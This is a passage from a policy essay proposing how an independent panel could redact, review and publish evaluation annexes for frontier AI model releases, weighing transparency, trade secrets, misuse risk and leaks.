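An independent gatekeeper is an improvement on the usual practice. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) withheld detailed chat logs and invited readers with legitimate interests to ask the corresponding author, who would consider each request. A scientist who thinks the study is wrong therefore has to ask one of the people she wants to criticise, whereas under the Microsoft arrangement she asks IBBIS. But Microsoft is an interested party, and its description of the arrangement gives no figures for how many people have applied or been refused.

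A panel could use the same method for its annexes. Open-model developers, university researchers and foreign regulators could apply to an outside committee, which would give most of them the analysis and very few of them the test materials. The committee would have to avoid admitting only people from large institutions, because an annex's most useful critics may work for small companies. In its framework for biological AI tools, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise proposes balancing security against fair access.

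### Who decides what to cut

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

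A developer can also change a report without cutting any conclusion. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises the same investigation, says OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though the researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. A release panel should let a developer mark passages as trade secrets, but not edit or veto the text.

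The following division of work is a proposal, drawn partly from the courts and from the FDA's experience:

| Task | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Propose cuts to prevent misuse | Specialists in the danger, with no stake in the release | Before the panel signs the ruling |
| Propose cuts to protect trade secrets | The developer | 10 days after it sees the draft |
| Decide on both | The panel | On publication |
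| Check the cuts and publish an attestation | An independent reviewer | On publication |
| Restore a passage | The reviewer, with a second specialist's agreement if the ground is misuse | 30 days after a challenge |
| Hear an appeal against restoring it | A judge with access to the annex | Before anyone publishes the passage |

The reviewer needs the power to order publication, because METR could criticise Anthropic's redactions but not reverse them. The second specialist is there because nobody can take back a passage the reviewer restores by mistake. A legislature or a court should appoint the reviewer, so that the reviewer does not owe the job to the panel or any developer.

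The developer, a dissenting member and any member of the public could challenge a cut. Outsiders wouldn't know what the passage said, so an advocate for publication with clearance to read it should be able to take up their challenge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would send disputed audit findings to a separate review board and keep any restrictions in force until the board had ruled. Likewise, a refusal would stand and a disputed passage would stay sealed while an appeal was pending.

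Every cut also needs a review date. The reviewer could reconsider annexes to refusals every six months. A yearly review is probably enough for annexes to approvals, where the hazard fades more slowly. Cuts made for commercial reasons could lapse after two years unless the developer showed that the information was still valuable.

What happens when a reviewer misses the review date should depend on why the passage was sealed. A passage sealed for commercial reasons would become public, but a hazardous one would stay sealed and the panel would have to announce the delay. Secrets about flaws do get out without being deliberately released. Garrity noticed that some flaws in Anthropic's ledger had apparently been repaired before Anthropic reported them, perhaps because someone else had also found them.

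The rule should also be simpler than the one in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), which sets a target of publishing after 90 days or after a repair, whichever comes first. Under that policy, the company would still generally wait 45 days after a repair before giving full technical details. The policy also allows a 14-day extension and other adjustments in extenuating circumstances. Each exception is sensible, but together they make it hard for an outsider to tell when the company is late. A panel could allow a single extension of fixed length and publish the reason for it.

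Each year the panel would publish:

- how many cases it opened, approved, refused and closed after a withdrawal
- how many approvals relied on the exception for models that people could already match
- how many passages it cut on each ground, how many people challenged and how many the reviewer restored
- how many annex reviews took place on time
- how many people applied to read an annex, and how many got access
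- how many rulings later evidence had contradicted, and any known leaks.

Some of these figures would identify individual cases if the panel had ruled on only three models that year. The panel could then combine figures from several years, as long as it had set the minimum number of rulings in advance.

### How much the panel should publish

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. The argument about publishing the reasons for rulings partly follows this wider dispute.

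Someone who favours release could fairly object that a band is not enough. The comparison with existing models decides the case, and it is easy to get wrong, as OpenAI's uneven comparison for gpt-oss showed. A mistaken refusal also harms people. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that startups, teachers and governments use open models for work they could not otherwise do, and that independent researchers can test them directly. On this view, a panel that wants to stop a release should publish all its evidence on marginal risk so that others can check it.

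The panel can publish its method, the number of models it compared, whether it retrained them equally and the date of the comparison. It can't safely publish the rest, because a full comparison would rank downloadable models by how much they help with weapons. It would do better to let supporters of open models choose some of the specialists who read the annex. Those specialists could state publicly whether they thought the comparison was fair, even if they couldn't say why. People who distrust the panel would still have to take someone's word for it, but they could rely on specialists from their own side.

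Some security specialists would instead publish only the outcome, because readers can combine harmless details into something hazardous, AI is making that easier, and the panel can always publish more later. The US government has come close to this position. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to pause its public reports. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and would give the details only to participating companies. Tech Policy Press noted that the programme apparently left out open-weight models.

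Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the government to publish the framework. Nolan (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who wanted oversight by a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

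Their complaint was mostly about the criteria, and the case for keeping those secret is weak, as HHS's published criteria for pathogen research show. The case for keeping the evidence secret is stronger, and the specialists may occasionally be right that a whole ruling should be secret. If a panel discovered a danger that nobody had thought of, even the ruling's heading might reveal too much. The model ruling's two broad headings only partly address this. But a panel that regularly published outcomes without reasons would leave the refused developer to explain them, as the FDA long left drug companies to do.

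Another group doubts that the annex would stay secret, because it would describe the most dangerous abilities of the most capable models in one place, and many people would want to steal it. Reuters reports that AI companies similarly worry about evaluators' staff taking secrets to rivals, and that one measure under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

The panel should write the annex assuming that it may leak. Members need to know how much the model helped and why they should believe the testers, but few need the working method for getting past the model's safeguards. The testers can keep that method separately, and the panel can record in the annex that a specialist has seen it. Readers could study the annex in a secure room without taking copies, much as the flu experts did in Geneva.

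Hash commitments also create a risk if someone steals the annex and publishes it. The thief would normally have to persuade people that it is genuine, but with the published hash anyone could confirm it in seconds. The random value prevents that check too, as long as the panel stores it apart from the annex and only the reviewer can use both.

These precautions would make a leak less likely and less harmful, but would not rule one out. The panel would have to store the test results even if it published no reasons, so the extra danger comes from writing the results up clearly and letting more people read them. For a few findings that danger may be too great, and the panel should then leave the detail with the testers and accept that its reviewer can check less.
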